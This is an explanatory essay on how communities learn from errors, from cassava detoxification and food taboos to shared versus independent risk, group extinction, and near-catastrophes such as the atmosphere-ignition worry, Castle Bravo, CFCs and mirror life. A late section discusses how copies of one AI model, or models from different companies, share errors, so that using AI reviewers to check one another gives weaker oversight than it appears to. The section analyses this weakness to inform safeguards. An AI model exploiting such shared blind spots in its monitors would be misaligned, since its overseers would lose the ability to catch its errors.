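Suppose a recipe has ten steps of half an hour each. One step removes a slow poison and the other nine are pointless, but the cook does not know which is which. Leaving out a step at random saves half an hour and carries a 1 in 10 chance of poisoning the family. Dropping steps one at a time would identify the useless ones only if the poison acted quickly enough to show which omission was a mistake. With a slow poison, copying every step is safer.

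Children do not copy everything, though. Gopnik cites studies in which they copied more when the demonstrator was still present. Their copying also varied with how well they understood the task and whether an action seemed deliberate or accidental. Children seem to assume that a knowledgeable adult is teaching them something. That assumption is reasonable for a child watching a parent cook, but it also makes children vulnerable to adults who are confidently wrong.

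### Do people need to copy blindly?

Hugo Mercier and Olivier Morin, who study how people reason and how traditions spread, doubt that cassava processing is an example of blind copying. In *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, they asked Dufour whether the final wait changed the bread. Dufour replied that it made the bread taste more like sourdough and improved its texture, and that people often commented on how well a woman made bread. Waiting also takes little effort, unlike grating and washing. So the women have a good reason to wait, even if they know nothing about cyanide.

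Other research suggests that people in traditional societies understand a great deal about what they do. Lightner, Heckelsmiller and Hagen, who analysed 547 ethnographic texts about experts in 55 cultures, write that people everywhere acquire a high level of conceptual knowledge about the natural world. A healer or cook who cannot explain a practice in chemical terms may still have carefully observed what works.

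Mercier and Morin concede that the taste for sour bread might come from tradition. People might first have copied others in waiting, then learned to like the result. To test this, they propose giving both kinds of bread to people from different cultures to see which they prefer. Even if everyone preferred sour bread, Henrich could still reply that taste explains why people wait but not why waiting keeps them healthy. People would still be protected without understanding how. *Cultural evolution* (2021) discusses a related study of what Hadza hunters in Tanzania, who live by hunting and gathering, understand about their bows. The study suggests that sophisticated technology can develop without anyone fully understanding it.

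The objection therefore does more to weaken the claim that people copy blindly than the claim that tradition protects them from unknown dangers. But if people wait only because they like sour bread, they may stop waiting when someone finds a quicker way to make it sour, and the bread will still contain cyanide.

Hunger can have the same effect. A reader's comment on Mercier and Morin's post quotes the physician Hans Rosling, who investigated an outbreak of paralysis in Mozambique in 1981. Everyone there knew that cassava needed three days of processing. But the harvest had failed, the government was paying high prices for processed cassava, and farmers sold all they had. They came home so hungry that they ate the roots straight from the field.

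According to Rosling, the tradition had worked so well that nobody in the area had ever heard of anyone getting this disease. By preventing it, the tradition had removed the evidence that it was necessary. People who have never seen the harm may find it easier to break the rule when doing so becomes profitable.

### Traditions that do harm

The same trust in elders can preserve useless or harmful practices. *Food taboo practices among pregnant women in Deder town, Eastern Ethiopia, 2024* cites evidence that pregnancy taboos contribute to undernutrition in mothers and foetuses. The studies it reviews commonly report taboos on milk, eggs, fruit, nuts and vegetables. A pregnant woman in Fiji who gives up barracuda can eat other fish, but a woman who gives up most of her sources of protein and vitamins may have nothing to replace them.

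People can also blame harm on the wrong cause. *Food Taboos and Cultural Beliefs Influence Food Choice and Dietary Preferences* reports that women in the Eastern Cape of South Africa blamed ringworm and weak immune systems in young children on mothers who had eaten fish, potatoes or peaches during pregnancy. Nobody has established this link. Many pregnant women eat potatoes and many children get ringworm, so anyone who expects a connection will find cases that seem to confirm it.

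Other rules benefit the people who enforce them. *Food taboos* describes peoples in Papua New Guinea who forbid women to eat fresh meat and certain fruits, and notes that part of a society may use taboos to keep some foods for itself. A learner who doesn't know a rule's purpose cannot easily tell whether it prevents poisoning or reserves the best meat for others.

*Is This Edible Anyway?* (2025) describes how cultures accumulate knowledge about which mushrooms are edible, and how they can lose it. A community that comes to find all mushrooms disgusting is safe from the poisonous ones, but in time nobody there will be able to identify the edible ones.

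### How a death becomes a warning

A community can learn about a danger from someone's mistake only if others survive it, see the harm and trace it to its cause. A snakebite easily meets these conditions, but slow poisons often do not, even when plenty of people survive.

Suppose that, as a precaution, one of the hundred foragers in the valley tastes a new plant each morning, and the others eat it the next day if the taster is still well. If the plant's poison kills overnight, only the taster dies, but if it takes three days, everyone dies, because the others will already have eaten the plant. Waiting a week would protect the others from this poison but not from one that takes a month, and they can't know in advance how long to wait.

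Delay also makes the cause harder to find. If someone tries a new plant every day and falls ill from a poison that takes ten days to act, there are about ten plants to suspect. If a food does its damage over years, people will have eaten thousands of meals, probably including every food in the region, before anyone falls ill.

A slow poison that affects only a few people may be almost impossible to notice. If a food raised the share of people who eventually develop a nerve disease from 2 to 4 percent, a village of 200 would expect eight cases instead of four over several decades. The number could easily vary that much by chance, and if everyone ate the food, there would be no healthier group for comparison.

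Henrich and Henrich describe one way useful practices can spread without anyone knowing why they work. If some learners in each generation copy the healthiest and most successful people, they will copy whatever keeps those people healthy, including habits that seem irrelevant. Competition among groups can have a similar effect if groups with safer customs grow faster. But both processes, like natural selection, give no warning of an error that harms everyone equally.

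### When nobody is left to report the error

A civilisation-scale error does irreversible harm to all or most of humanity. If it killed everyone, nobody could pass on a warning. Any survivors could describe what went wrong, but the civilisation that needed the warning might be gone. Human traditions and the training texts of language models therefore contain no first-hand account of an error that ended humanity, so people have to learn about such dangers in other ways.

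One source is near misses. Airlines learn a great deal from incidents in which two planes almost collide, partly because crashes have shown which kinds of incident are serious. Nobody can check near misses with extinction in this way, so it is hard to know how near they were. If each near miss had a 1 in 10 chance of becoming a catastrophe, ten near misses would pass without one about 35 percent of the time. If the chance were 1 in 100, they would do so about 90 percent of the time. For ordinary accidents, a clean record would therefore be evidence for the lower chance. It is weaker evidence when the catastrophe is extinction, for the same reason that humanity's survival so far is, although philosophers disagree about how much weaker.

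Near misses are more useful for finding out how a disaster could begin. If a plant explodes only when a valve, an alarm and an operator all fail, engineers can learn what to repair from an incident in which only the valve and the alarm failed. They can learn this way only when the danger develops in stages. Heaven or Hell has no near misses to study, because a single unmarked choice decides everything that follows.

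Small experiments can help with the parts of a problem that do not depend on scale. A cook can test an unknown food by feeding a scrap to an animal, although even this can mislead, since slugs eat death cap mushrooms without apparent harm. Scale matters more with a new crop, which may thrive on one farm for years without showing what would happen if a blight struck when a whole country depended on it.

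Theory sometimes lets people identify a danger before it harms anyone. A chemist can measure the cyanide in a new variety of cassava and reject it before anyone eats it. This is a large improvement on tradition, through which people could learn about a poison only after it had harmed someone. But the chemist knows how much cyanide is dangerous because it has already harmed people and animals, which fits Kosoy's view of foresight. Such predictions are most reliable when a new danger consists of familiar parts that behave in familiar ways.

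Theory is less reliable when a danger is of a new kind or appears only at full scale. A chemist in 1861 could have tested nardoo for every known poison and declared it safe, because nobody yet knew that a food could kill by destroying a vitamin. Wills's weakness was at least evidence that something was wrong, and the Yandruwandha could have shown him how to prepare the plant. If a theory wrongly predicts that a worldwide experiment will be safe, there may be no unaffected people to learn from and no time to revise the theory. Researchers can test the theory on smaller events first, but they still have to judge whether its predictions will hold for the largest one.

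## Many learners who do not all fail at once

Kosoy pointed out that natural selection and tradition are themselves forms of trial and error. In both, a whole population does the learning. A mutation that makes a goat slightly bolder is a trial, and so is a village's new way of preparing a root. Most trials fail or make little difference. The goats and villages that fail leave fewer descendants or imitators, and others take their place.

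This can work even if nobody is careful or understands the danger, but only if the failures are separate. A risk is independent if it strikes members of a population separately, and shared if it strikes them all at once. The two can look identical to each person exposed, as the foragers' separate meals and shared pot did.

### Equal losses, unequal prospects

Suppose there are two populations of 10,000 people. In the first, each person independently has a 1 percent chance of dying young from some danger. About 100 people die of it in each generation, and the survivors' children replace them. In the second, there is a 1 percent chance in each generation that the danger kills everyone, and otherwise it harms nobody. As long as the second population exists, each member faces the same 1 percent risk, and the expected loss is also 100 people per generation.

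This danger will practically never wipe out the first population, because the chance that it kills all 10,000 people in the same generation is 1 in 10^20,000. The second population has a 37 percent chance (0.99^100) of lasting 100 generations, or roughly 2,500 years. That chance falls to 0.7 percent for 500 generations and to about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 generations.

The same contrast holds for groups whose members live and die together. Suppose the 10,000 people form 100 bands, each with its own 1 percent chance of dying out in a generation, and other bands resettle the valley of any band that dies out. A plague with a 1 in 1,000 chance per generation of killing every band would cause only a tenth as many expected deaths as the separate misfortunes, but it is practically the only thing that could end the species. Dividing the same people into 200 bands would not reduce that risk.

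### Geometric mean growth

Shared risk also slows a population's growth when it kills only some of the members. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, explain this by comparing two types of individual whose members face the same odds. Suppose each parent has either 1.6 or 0.5 surviving offspring, with equal probability. (As in many such models, each offspring has one parent.)

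If each member of a large population has its own luck, about half do well and half do badly in every generation. The population therefore grows by the ordinary average, a factor of 1.05 per generation, and is about 130 times larger after 100 generations.

If all members share their luck, the population multiplies by 1.6 in a good generation and by 0.5 in a bad one. After 50 good and 50 bad generations, it has shrunk to about 1/70,000 of its original size. Its typical growth per generation is the geometric mean of the two factors, √(1.6 × 0.5), or about 0.89. The geometric mean is always below the ordinary average unless the factors are equal. If one of the factors is zero, so is the geometric mean, because earlier growth cannot bring back a population that has died out.

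Both types have the same average size over all possible histories. The second type nearly disappears in most of them, but a few extremely lucky histories raise its average.

In Robson and Robalino's example, a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year and leaves 3 percent of people alive. It adds about one percentage point to each person's yearly risk of death, but it lowers the population's long-run growth rate by about 3.5 percentage points, since 0.01 × ln(0.03) is about −0.035.

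### Did evolution make people wary of shared risk?

Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, concluded that natural selection should favour individuals who are more averse to shared risk than to independent risk. Over many generations, a type whose members gamble separately outgrows a type whose members all win or lose together. Robson and Orr (2021) suggest that this may help explain why people invest less in the stock market than their attitudes to other risks would predict.

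The result depends on how the model treats time. Robson's model has distinct generations, each of which gambles once. Robatto and Szentes (2013) let births and deaths happen continuously, at rates that do not depend on age. If such a population grows at 4 percent a year half the time and shrinks at 2 percent the other half, its long-run growth rate is 1 percent, the same as under steady growth at the average rate. Shared risk then slows growth no more than independent risk does. Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Evolved attitudes to idiosyncratic and aggregate risk in age-structured populations*, found that the two kinds of risk generally do affect growth differently when birth or death rates depend on age, but that shared risk in the fertility of young adults can increase growth.

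*On the biological foundation of risk preferences* distinguishes natural disasters, which cut a population's size at once, from changes in birth and death rates. The dispute matters less for disasters, because a sudden loss multiplies the whole population by some fraction no matter how the model treats time.

Robson and Robalino also describe experiments that Oprea and Robalino published in 2024. Each participant chose how many boxes to stack, up to 50, and a laser then fired at a random height. The participant earned money for every box if the laser missed the stack, and nothing if it hit. A person indifferent to risk would stack 25 boxes, but participants playing alone stacked 19.5 on average.

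In another version, the participant's choice also set the height of 30 other people's stacks, and one laser decided everyone's result. Participants became slightly but significantly more cautious, and the change was about as large as the difference between men and women in such tests. They might have disliked gambling with other people's money, so in a further version they chose only for themselves but still shared the laser with 30 others. They were again more cautious than when alone. The extra caution disappeared when the experimenters set up the game so that participants tended to win if the others lost.

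The experiments support the prediction, but they do not show that people want to protect the group. Someone who wants to be richer than others also has a reason to dislike a gamble that they win only when everybody else wins. In one version of the theory that Robson and Robalino discuss, selection favours individuals who maximise their number of offspring relative to other people's, so people may have evolved to care about relative success.

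The theory also assumes that people who avoid a risk that others take will escape its consequences. A family that plants a different crop from its neighbours may survive a blight that ruins them, and its habits can then spread. The assumption fails for a danger that kills cautious and reckless people alike.

### What happens when groups fail

Whole groups have often failed while others survived. In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used ethnographic records from New Guinea to estimate how often clans died out. Turchin reports in *The New Guinea Puzzle* that between 1.6 and 31.3 percent of clans disappeared per 25-year generation, depending on the people studied, with a median of 16.7 percent. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* cites the same research for a rate of 10 percent. Half of the clans would disappear within about 95 years at the median rate, or about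 165 years at the 10 percent rate.

Most members of these clans survived. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, explain that defeated people usually fled to other groups, which took them in. The clan broke up, and its customs could disappear, while its former members learned those of their new group. A population can therefore discard a group's way of life with far fewer deaths than the extinction rate suggests.

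The process is still slow. Suppose clans with a useful custom have a 10 percent chance of disappearing in each generation, clans without it have a 20 percent chance, and surviving clans divide to fill the gaps. The ratio of clans with the custom to clans without it then grows by 12.5 percent per generation. If one clan in ten has the custom at first, half of all clans will have it after about 470 years. If one in a hundred has it at first, this takes about 975 years.

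Larger groups fail much less often. Turchin points out that New Guinea has more than 1,000 languages, which suggests that entire language groups have rarely replaced one another, even though clans within them fought constantly. There are also fewer large groups to compare.

It is also unclear what anyone learned from the clans' failures. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich acknowledge that the New Guinea records contain little information on which customs helped clans survive. They find better evidence in southern Sudan, where marriage payments in cattle helped the Nuer maintain larger tribes than the neighbouring Dinka did. The Nuer could therefore assemble larger forces, and they expanded at the Dinka's expense in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Here a custom spread because it helped people win fights, which is different from helping them avoid disasters.

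Some researchers doubt that selection among groups explains much of this history. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* describes the philosopher Kim Sterelny's objection that people learn from many others as well as from their surroundings, so customs lack the clear lines of descent that genes have. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* notes that in some supposed cases of group selection, individuals are copying a successful group or moving to it. Both objections concern how good customs spread, but copying and migration still require a second group that did something different and fared better.

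### When selection drives a population extinct

Competition within a group can also destroy the group. Biologists speak of evolutionary suicide when natural selection within a population favours a trait that drives it extinct.

Suppose fish in a lake depend on a weed for shelter. Greedy fish eat the weed, which gives them 10 percent more surviving offspring than restrained fish in the same lake. But this leaves less shelter for all the fish. A restrained fish has 1.2 surviving offspring when no fish are greedy, and this number falls steadily towards 0.8 as the greedy share approaches 100 percent.

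Greedy fish always do better than their restrained neighbours, so their share keeps rising. If one fish in a thousand is greedy at first, about 65 percent are greedy after 79 generations, and the population begins to shrink. Once nearly all the fish are greedy, the population shrinks by about 12 percent per generation. Even then, a fish that stopped eating the weed would have fewer offspring than the others.

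The fish die out because the example assumes the damage continues as they become scarce. In many real populations, the weed would grow back as the fish declined, and their numbers would stop falling. Evolutionary suicide requires something that prevents this recovery, such as a threshold below which the weed or the fish cannot reproduce.

Mathematical models show that runaway competition within a species can drive it extinct, but the evidence from nature is thin. Barrett and Armstrong (2023), in *Climate change adaptation and the back of the invisible hand*, say only that this can happen in principle. The clearest demonstrations come from laboratories. In *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites* (2003), Fiegna and Velicer mixed normal soil bacteria with "cheaters", which formed few spores by themselves but benefited from the others' cooperation in forming them. Some cheaters spread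 until the mixed population crashed, and some populations died out.

Fossils provide indirect evidence. *High male sexual investment as a driver of extinction in fossil ostracods* (2018) estimated that species of these small crustaceans whose males invested most in reproduction went extinct about ten times as fast as those whose males invested least. Competition for mates may have left the high-investment species less able to cope with change, but the fossils do not show why they went extinct.

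Having many lakes would help the fish. If greedy fish emptied one lake, restrained fish from another could recolonise it once the weed had recovered. With a single lake, nothing would correct the process.

### A population of one

Waring, Wood and Szathmáry (2024) argue in *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene* that humanity now faces a similar problem on a single planet. In their view, competition among groups has driven human evolution over the very long term. Groups that found better ways to use their surroundings together, such as cooperative hunting or irrigation, grew and replaced or absorbed others. This required many groups, so that some could fail while others spread.

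They add that people can usually exploit a resource before they can manage it. For example, treaties limited whaling only after whales had become scarce. Rules also work best within a society large enough to enforce them, which is why pollution fines are stronger within countries than between them.

Waring and colleagues think that lasting solutions to planet-wide problems, such as climate change, will require global laws and technical systems. Selection among groups could produce these only if there were many global societies, some failing while others prospered and spread. But, as they put it, "we have only one patch." Meanwhile, competition among existing countries favours those that take more from the shared environment, because a country that limits its fishing leaves more fish for its rivals.

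The nations and companies that compete today are also poorly suited to the task. Waring and colleagues count about 200 nations, with a typical generation of about 250 years, and an estimated 300 million companies, which last less than 20 years on average. Companies should therefore adapt much faster than nations. But a company does not depend on keeping a territory healthy, so selection tends to favour companies that acquire resources even if doing so harms other people or causes damage later.

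This bleak argument rests on a theory that Waring and colleagues themselves call new and untested. If competition among groups has had less influence on human history than they suppose, as Sterelny's objection implies, then losing it matters less. Waring and colleagues also limit their conclusion. They note that stopping climate change requires far less cooperation than merging humanity into one tightly unified society, and that countries have already agreed on some global rules, including the Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They add that the models of how groups evolve to manage resources leave out foresight.

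Richerson, Boyd and Efferson (2024) give foresight a central role in *Agentic processes in cultural evolution*. They compare policy-making to animal breeding, in which people choose which animals reproduce instead of waiting for natural selection. Governments can likewise change an institution before it causes a disaster. After two world wars, governments created the United Nations, partly to prevent a third. Richerson and his co-authors judge that such efforts have had real but far from complete success. Barrett and Armstrong also call for deliberate action, because nothing in cultural evolution guarantees that its results will be good for people.

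These responses show that a single global society can solve problems that selection among groups cannot. But they require people to understand the problem, which selection does not. The Montreal Protocol is encouraging partly because the danger was easy to study. Chemists warned about it in 1974, researchers reported the ozone hole in 1985, and governments signed the agreement in 1987, while the damage was still largely reversible. If there had been many planets with different policies, those with the right policy could have survived while the others died out, even if nobody there understood the chemistry.

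### Many bets on an unknown future

In *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) argue that evolution can cope with unforeseen dangers in a way that machine learning mostly cannot. The title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risk, where the odds can be measured, from uncertainty, where they cannot. A casino can calculate its odds of losing a bet, but someone living before the invention of the wheel could not have estimated the odds of a road accident.

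Lehman and colleagues compare two strategies. Machine learning mostly uses "anticipate-and-train", in which developers collect the problems they expect, train one system to solve them and release it into a changing world. Evolution uses "diversify-and-filter", in which each species is in effect a bet on what the future will be like, and mutations keep adding different bets. Species also change one another's surroundings, which continually tests them in new ways. The species that survive have often coped with dangers that no one could have listed in advance.

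Zebra mussels from Europe reached the North American Great Lakes in ships' ballast water in the 1980s and spread rapidly, although they had never lived there. By contrast, a program that has learned to classify mushrooms by cap size and thickness may label a new species edible because its measurements fall between those of two edible ones, though a sensible forager would leave it alone.

Training harder on expected problems can make a system more fragile. Lehman and colleagues compare this to an aircraft that carries only enough fuel to reach its destination, which is efficient until something unexpected happens. They also cite the mortgage crisis of 2007, which resulted partly from the assumption that large numbers of risky loans would not fail together.

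The zebra mussels are a somewhat unrepresentative success, because people notice the species that take over a lake and rarely hear about those that arrive and die. Lehman and colleagues also think that even a full-scale nuclear war would probably not end evolution on Earth, but life's overall durability does little to protect any one species. Diversify-and-filter discards bad bets by letting them fail, so it is suitable only where each failure leaves the other bets intact.

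Some of their examples of fragile AI date from January 2025, and AI systems have improved greatly since. They acknowledged that such failures were a "moving target" and see no reason why machine learning could not adopt evolution's strategy. But better training does not by itself create diversity, and if everyone uses the best available system, they are in effect all making the same bet.

### A million copies of one learner

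A company can run a million copies of an AI model at once, but they all have the same training. If that training left the model with a mistaken belief about which commands are safe, every copy is likely to have that belief.

Suppose several AI reviewers check a plan for a dangerous flaw, and each reviewer misses 10 percent of such flaws. A flawed plan goes ahead only if all of them miss the flaw. The table compares reviewers whose errors are independent, reviewers that always make the same errors, and a mixed case in which every reviewer misses the same 5 percent of flaws and the remaining errors are independent.

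| Number of reviewers | Independent errors | Some shared errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 percent | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| 2 | 1 percent | 5.3 percent | 10 percent |
| 3 | 0.1 percent | 5.0 percent | 10 percent |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 5.0 percent | 10 percent |

In the mixed case, the second reviewer helps considerably, but further reviewers add almost nothing. Real copies of a model usually fall between the last two columns. Their answers include some randomness, and they may have different instructions, so one copy can catch another's slip. They are much less likely to catch an error that comes from their shared training.

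Using models from different companies does not fully solve the problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to make more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies.

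*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Models also tended to give higher scores to models that resembled them. A developer who uses one AI system to check another may therefore be least likely to catch the errors that both systems make.

These studies used test questions, so they do not measure how often different models would take the same dangerous action. Some questions may also have a tempting wrong answer that would mislead people too, or an error in the answer key. But the results are strong evidence against treating each additional model as an independent check.

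If developers notice one copy's mistake, they can correct all the others within hours, whereas a community of human foragers may take generations to spread a warning. To benefit from this speed, developers have to let a few copies try something first, as foragers did when they tasted plants in turn. If every copy acts at once, or the first mistake harms everyone, the correction comes too late.

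## Human decisions with worldwide stakes

Since the 1940s, governments, companies and laboratories have several times taken or considered steps that might have harmed all of humanity. Humanity has survived so far, but the reasons differ greatly from case to case.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942, about eight physicists met in Berkeley, California, to work on the theory of atomic bombs. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air, which is mostly nitrogen. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei fuse, and the energy released might make more of them fuse, until the reaction spread through the whole atmosphere.

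Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, was worried enough to cross the country to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity, as Ord (2022) recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*. Meanwhile another of the physicists, Hans Bethe, did a quick calculation. In an interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he remembered finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely".

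Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in a secret report in 1946, the year after Trinity, the first bomb test. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain the argument in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*. Fusion would add energy to the hot air, but hot electrons would also give off X-rays, which would escape through the air and carry energy away. If the air always loses energy faster than it gains it, the reaction dies out wherever it starts.

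Nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately overestimated the danger. They assumed that nuclei fused whenever they collided hard enough, and that every fusion released as much energy as it plausibly could. Even so, according to the forum post *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, the air always lost energy at least 1.6 times as fast as it gained it, and the margin was that narrow only at billions of degrees. To sustain the reaction, a bomb would have needed to heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius to such temperatures, and the Trinity bomb fell short of this by a factor of about 100 million.

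The post was a reply to an OpenAI researcher's comment on a 2026 petition for pacing AI development. The researcher had written that the physicists thought they might ignite the atmosphere and went ahead anyway. The post argues that the physicists had already ruled out igniting the atmosphere. Bethe's recollection supports that view, since he told Horgan that he felt completely certain at the time of the test and worried only that the bomb would not go off. Wiescher and Langanke are more cautious, because nobody could call ignition impossible without measurements.

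The odds are also disputed. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Compton had approved the test after calculating the chance of disaster. Horgan gives the figure as slightly less than one in three million, but Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* gives it as three in a million, about nine times as high. Bethe replied that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there was no chance at all.

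None of these figures allows for a mistake in the calculation. Suppose a calculation puts the risk at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 percent chance that it is seriously flawed. If the risk would then be 1 in 1,000, the overall risk is about 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times the calculated one. Ord thinks the physicists were badly placed to catch such a flaw, because wartime secrecy ruled out outside review and they had strong reasons to want the bomb. A separate team could have repeated the analysis, and another could have made the best case against going ahead.

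Exaggerated assumptions protect better against a wrong number than against a process that everyone has overlooked. The 1946 report said that "some other less simple mode of burning" might exist, and called for further work. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee measured the reaction and found that nitrogen fuses less readily than Teller's team had assumed. So a correct theory protected people here, but they had relied on it for years before anyone tested it.

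### Castle Bravo

An overlooked process did cause an accident nine years after Trinity. On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb design, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, its designers expected a yield of five or six megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons, about 1,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers knew that lithium-6 would produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, but they assumed that the lithium-7, which made up about 60 percent of the lithium, would contribute nothing. But fast neutrons also split lithium-7, producing tritium. Ord writes that the lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6.

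Fallout from the Castle Bravo nuclear test reached inhabited islands within hours. *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) reports that the military had to evacuate three atolls and that about 665 islanders received too much radiation. The fallout also reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) describes worldwide outrage and pressure to ban nuclear tests.

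Ord sees Bravo as a reason to doubt the wartime calculation, since the scientists of 1954 had more time and knew more about fusion but still made a serious error. The comparison is not quite fair, because the Bravo scientists were predicting the most likely yield, while Teller's team was looking for an upper limit. Anyone who wanted an upper limit for Bravo would have counted all the lithium as fuel. But the accident does show that experts can be confident that a material is inert and be wrong.

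The damage stayed regional because a bomb's reaction stops when its fuel runs out. If the physicists had made a similar error about nitrogen, the whole atmosphere would have been fuel.

### Chemicals that seemed harmless

When chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, around 1930, nobody knew that they would endanger the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. CFCs were meant to replace refrigerants that were poisonous or flammable. They are neither, and they barely react with anything near the ground. But because they are so stable, they last long enough to drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it on to another oxygen atom, and can then repeat the process, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

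Companies had been making CFCs for more than 40 years when Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out in 1974 that these chemicals could destroy the ozone layer. Their theory did not predict the most dramatic effect, the ozone hole over Antarctica, because nobody had yet accounted for reactions on cloud particles in the very cold polar air.

Governments could still act in time, because the damage built up over decades and is reversible. Sunlight keeps making new ozone, and CFCs slowly disappear from the air once production stops. In 2022 the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme projected that ozone over Antarctica would return to its 1980 level by about 2066.

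Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, said in his Nobel lecture that humanity had been extremely lucky that manufacturers developed CFCs instead of bromine compounds. Atom for atom, bromine is almost a hundred times as dangerous to ozone as the chlorine in CFCs. If manufacturers had developed bromine compounds, Crutzen said, the world would have faced a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before scientists had the knowledge or instruments to find the cause.

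Without the Montreal Protocol's limits on CFCs, luck would not have been enough to protect the ozone layer. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3 percent a year. That world had lost 17 percent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065. By then, the summer sun in a city such as Washington could burn skin in about five minutes.

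### An attack that existed only on screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at the Pentagon, the Strategic Air Command and the US air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack. Data from a simulated attack had got into the live warning system.

The officers on duty knew that computers could give false warnings, so they checked directly with the radar stations and satellites. None had detected any missiles, and the alarm was over in about six minutes. By then fighter aircraft had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. In a 1980 report to the Senate, Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked, because people had caught the machine's error.

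The military's procedures were the main safeguard here, since they gave officers a second source of information to check before doing anything drastic. Everything the officers did in those six minutes was also easy to undo. Unlike ballistic missiles, aircraft can be recalled after launch. It helped that there was no confrontation with the Soviet Union that week to make an attack seem likely.

The procedures had to work often. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 alarms that needed evaluation in the 18 months to June 1980, and four that were more serious, which is about 100 a year. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a war, the risk would have been about 1 percent a year, and the chance of 40 such years without war would still have been two in three. A long peace is therefore poor evidence that the alarms were much less dangerous than that.

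### From recombinant DNA to mirror life

In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried that common gut bacteria might acquire genes for toxins, antibiotic resistance or tumours and then spread among people. They acknowledged in their letter that they had few data and that nobody had demonstrated this potential risk.

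According to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025), scientists who met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 agreed that recombinant DNA research should continue under strict guidelines. They matched the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment and recommended using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. This let researchers start with small, recoverable trials. No harm appeared, and the US authorities later relaxed their rules. The pause in research before the meeting may not have prevented any disaster, because the experiments may have been fairly safe, but it did little harm and would have mattered a great deal if they had been dangerous.

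Mirror life is a harder case. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life uses right-handed DNA and left-handed proteins, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) explains that mirror bacteria could evade immune systems, predators and most medicines, which work on molecules of the natural handedness. The bacteria could then spread through the environment and do irreversible harm to people, animals and plants.

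Mirror bacteria might not spread, because they could not digest many natural nutrients. But The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* suggests that they might spread anyway because nothing would eat them, and that someone could engineer them to digest more. Releasing a few to find out would be the error that people want to avoid. Researchers could try to build a weakened strain first, as they did with ordinary bacteria in the 1970s, but this would show others how to build one that was not weakened.

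In December 2024 an international group of scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria on present knowledge, but that work on mirror molecules for medicine should continue. Some members had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it, and they believed that nobody was still pursuing mirror bacteria. Their warning led to further meetings, including one recorded in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). In January 2025 the Congressional Research Service wrote that mirror life was not yet feasible and that some scientists thought it was more than ten years away.

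Mirror life was still hypothetical in the summer of 2026. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes the biologist John Glass as saying that pretty much everyone agrees with that description, but adds that preventing mirror life is proving harder than one might think. One difficulty is deciding which research to allow, since a mirror version of the cell's protein-making machinery would help chemists produce drugs but would also be a step towards a mirror cell. In July 2026 RAND advised the United States to work openly with other scientific powers, especially China, because it considers secrecy unworkable. In November Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reported that scientists may now be able to detect mirror organisms. Detection could help contain an early leak, but it would not restore an environment that the organisms had already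 overrun.

Wide agreement gives little protection if a single laboratory can act alone. Ord describes this problem, known in philosophy as the unilateralist's curse. Suppose 20 laboratories can build a dangerous organism, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. If they decide independently, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will build it.

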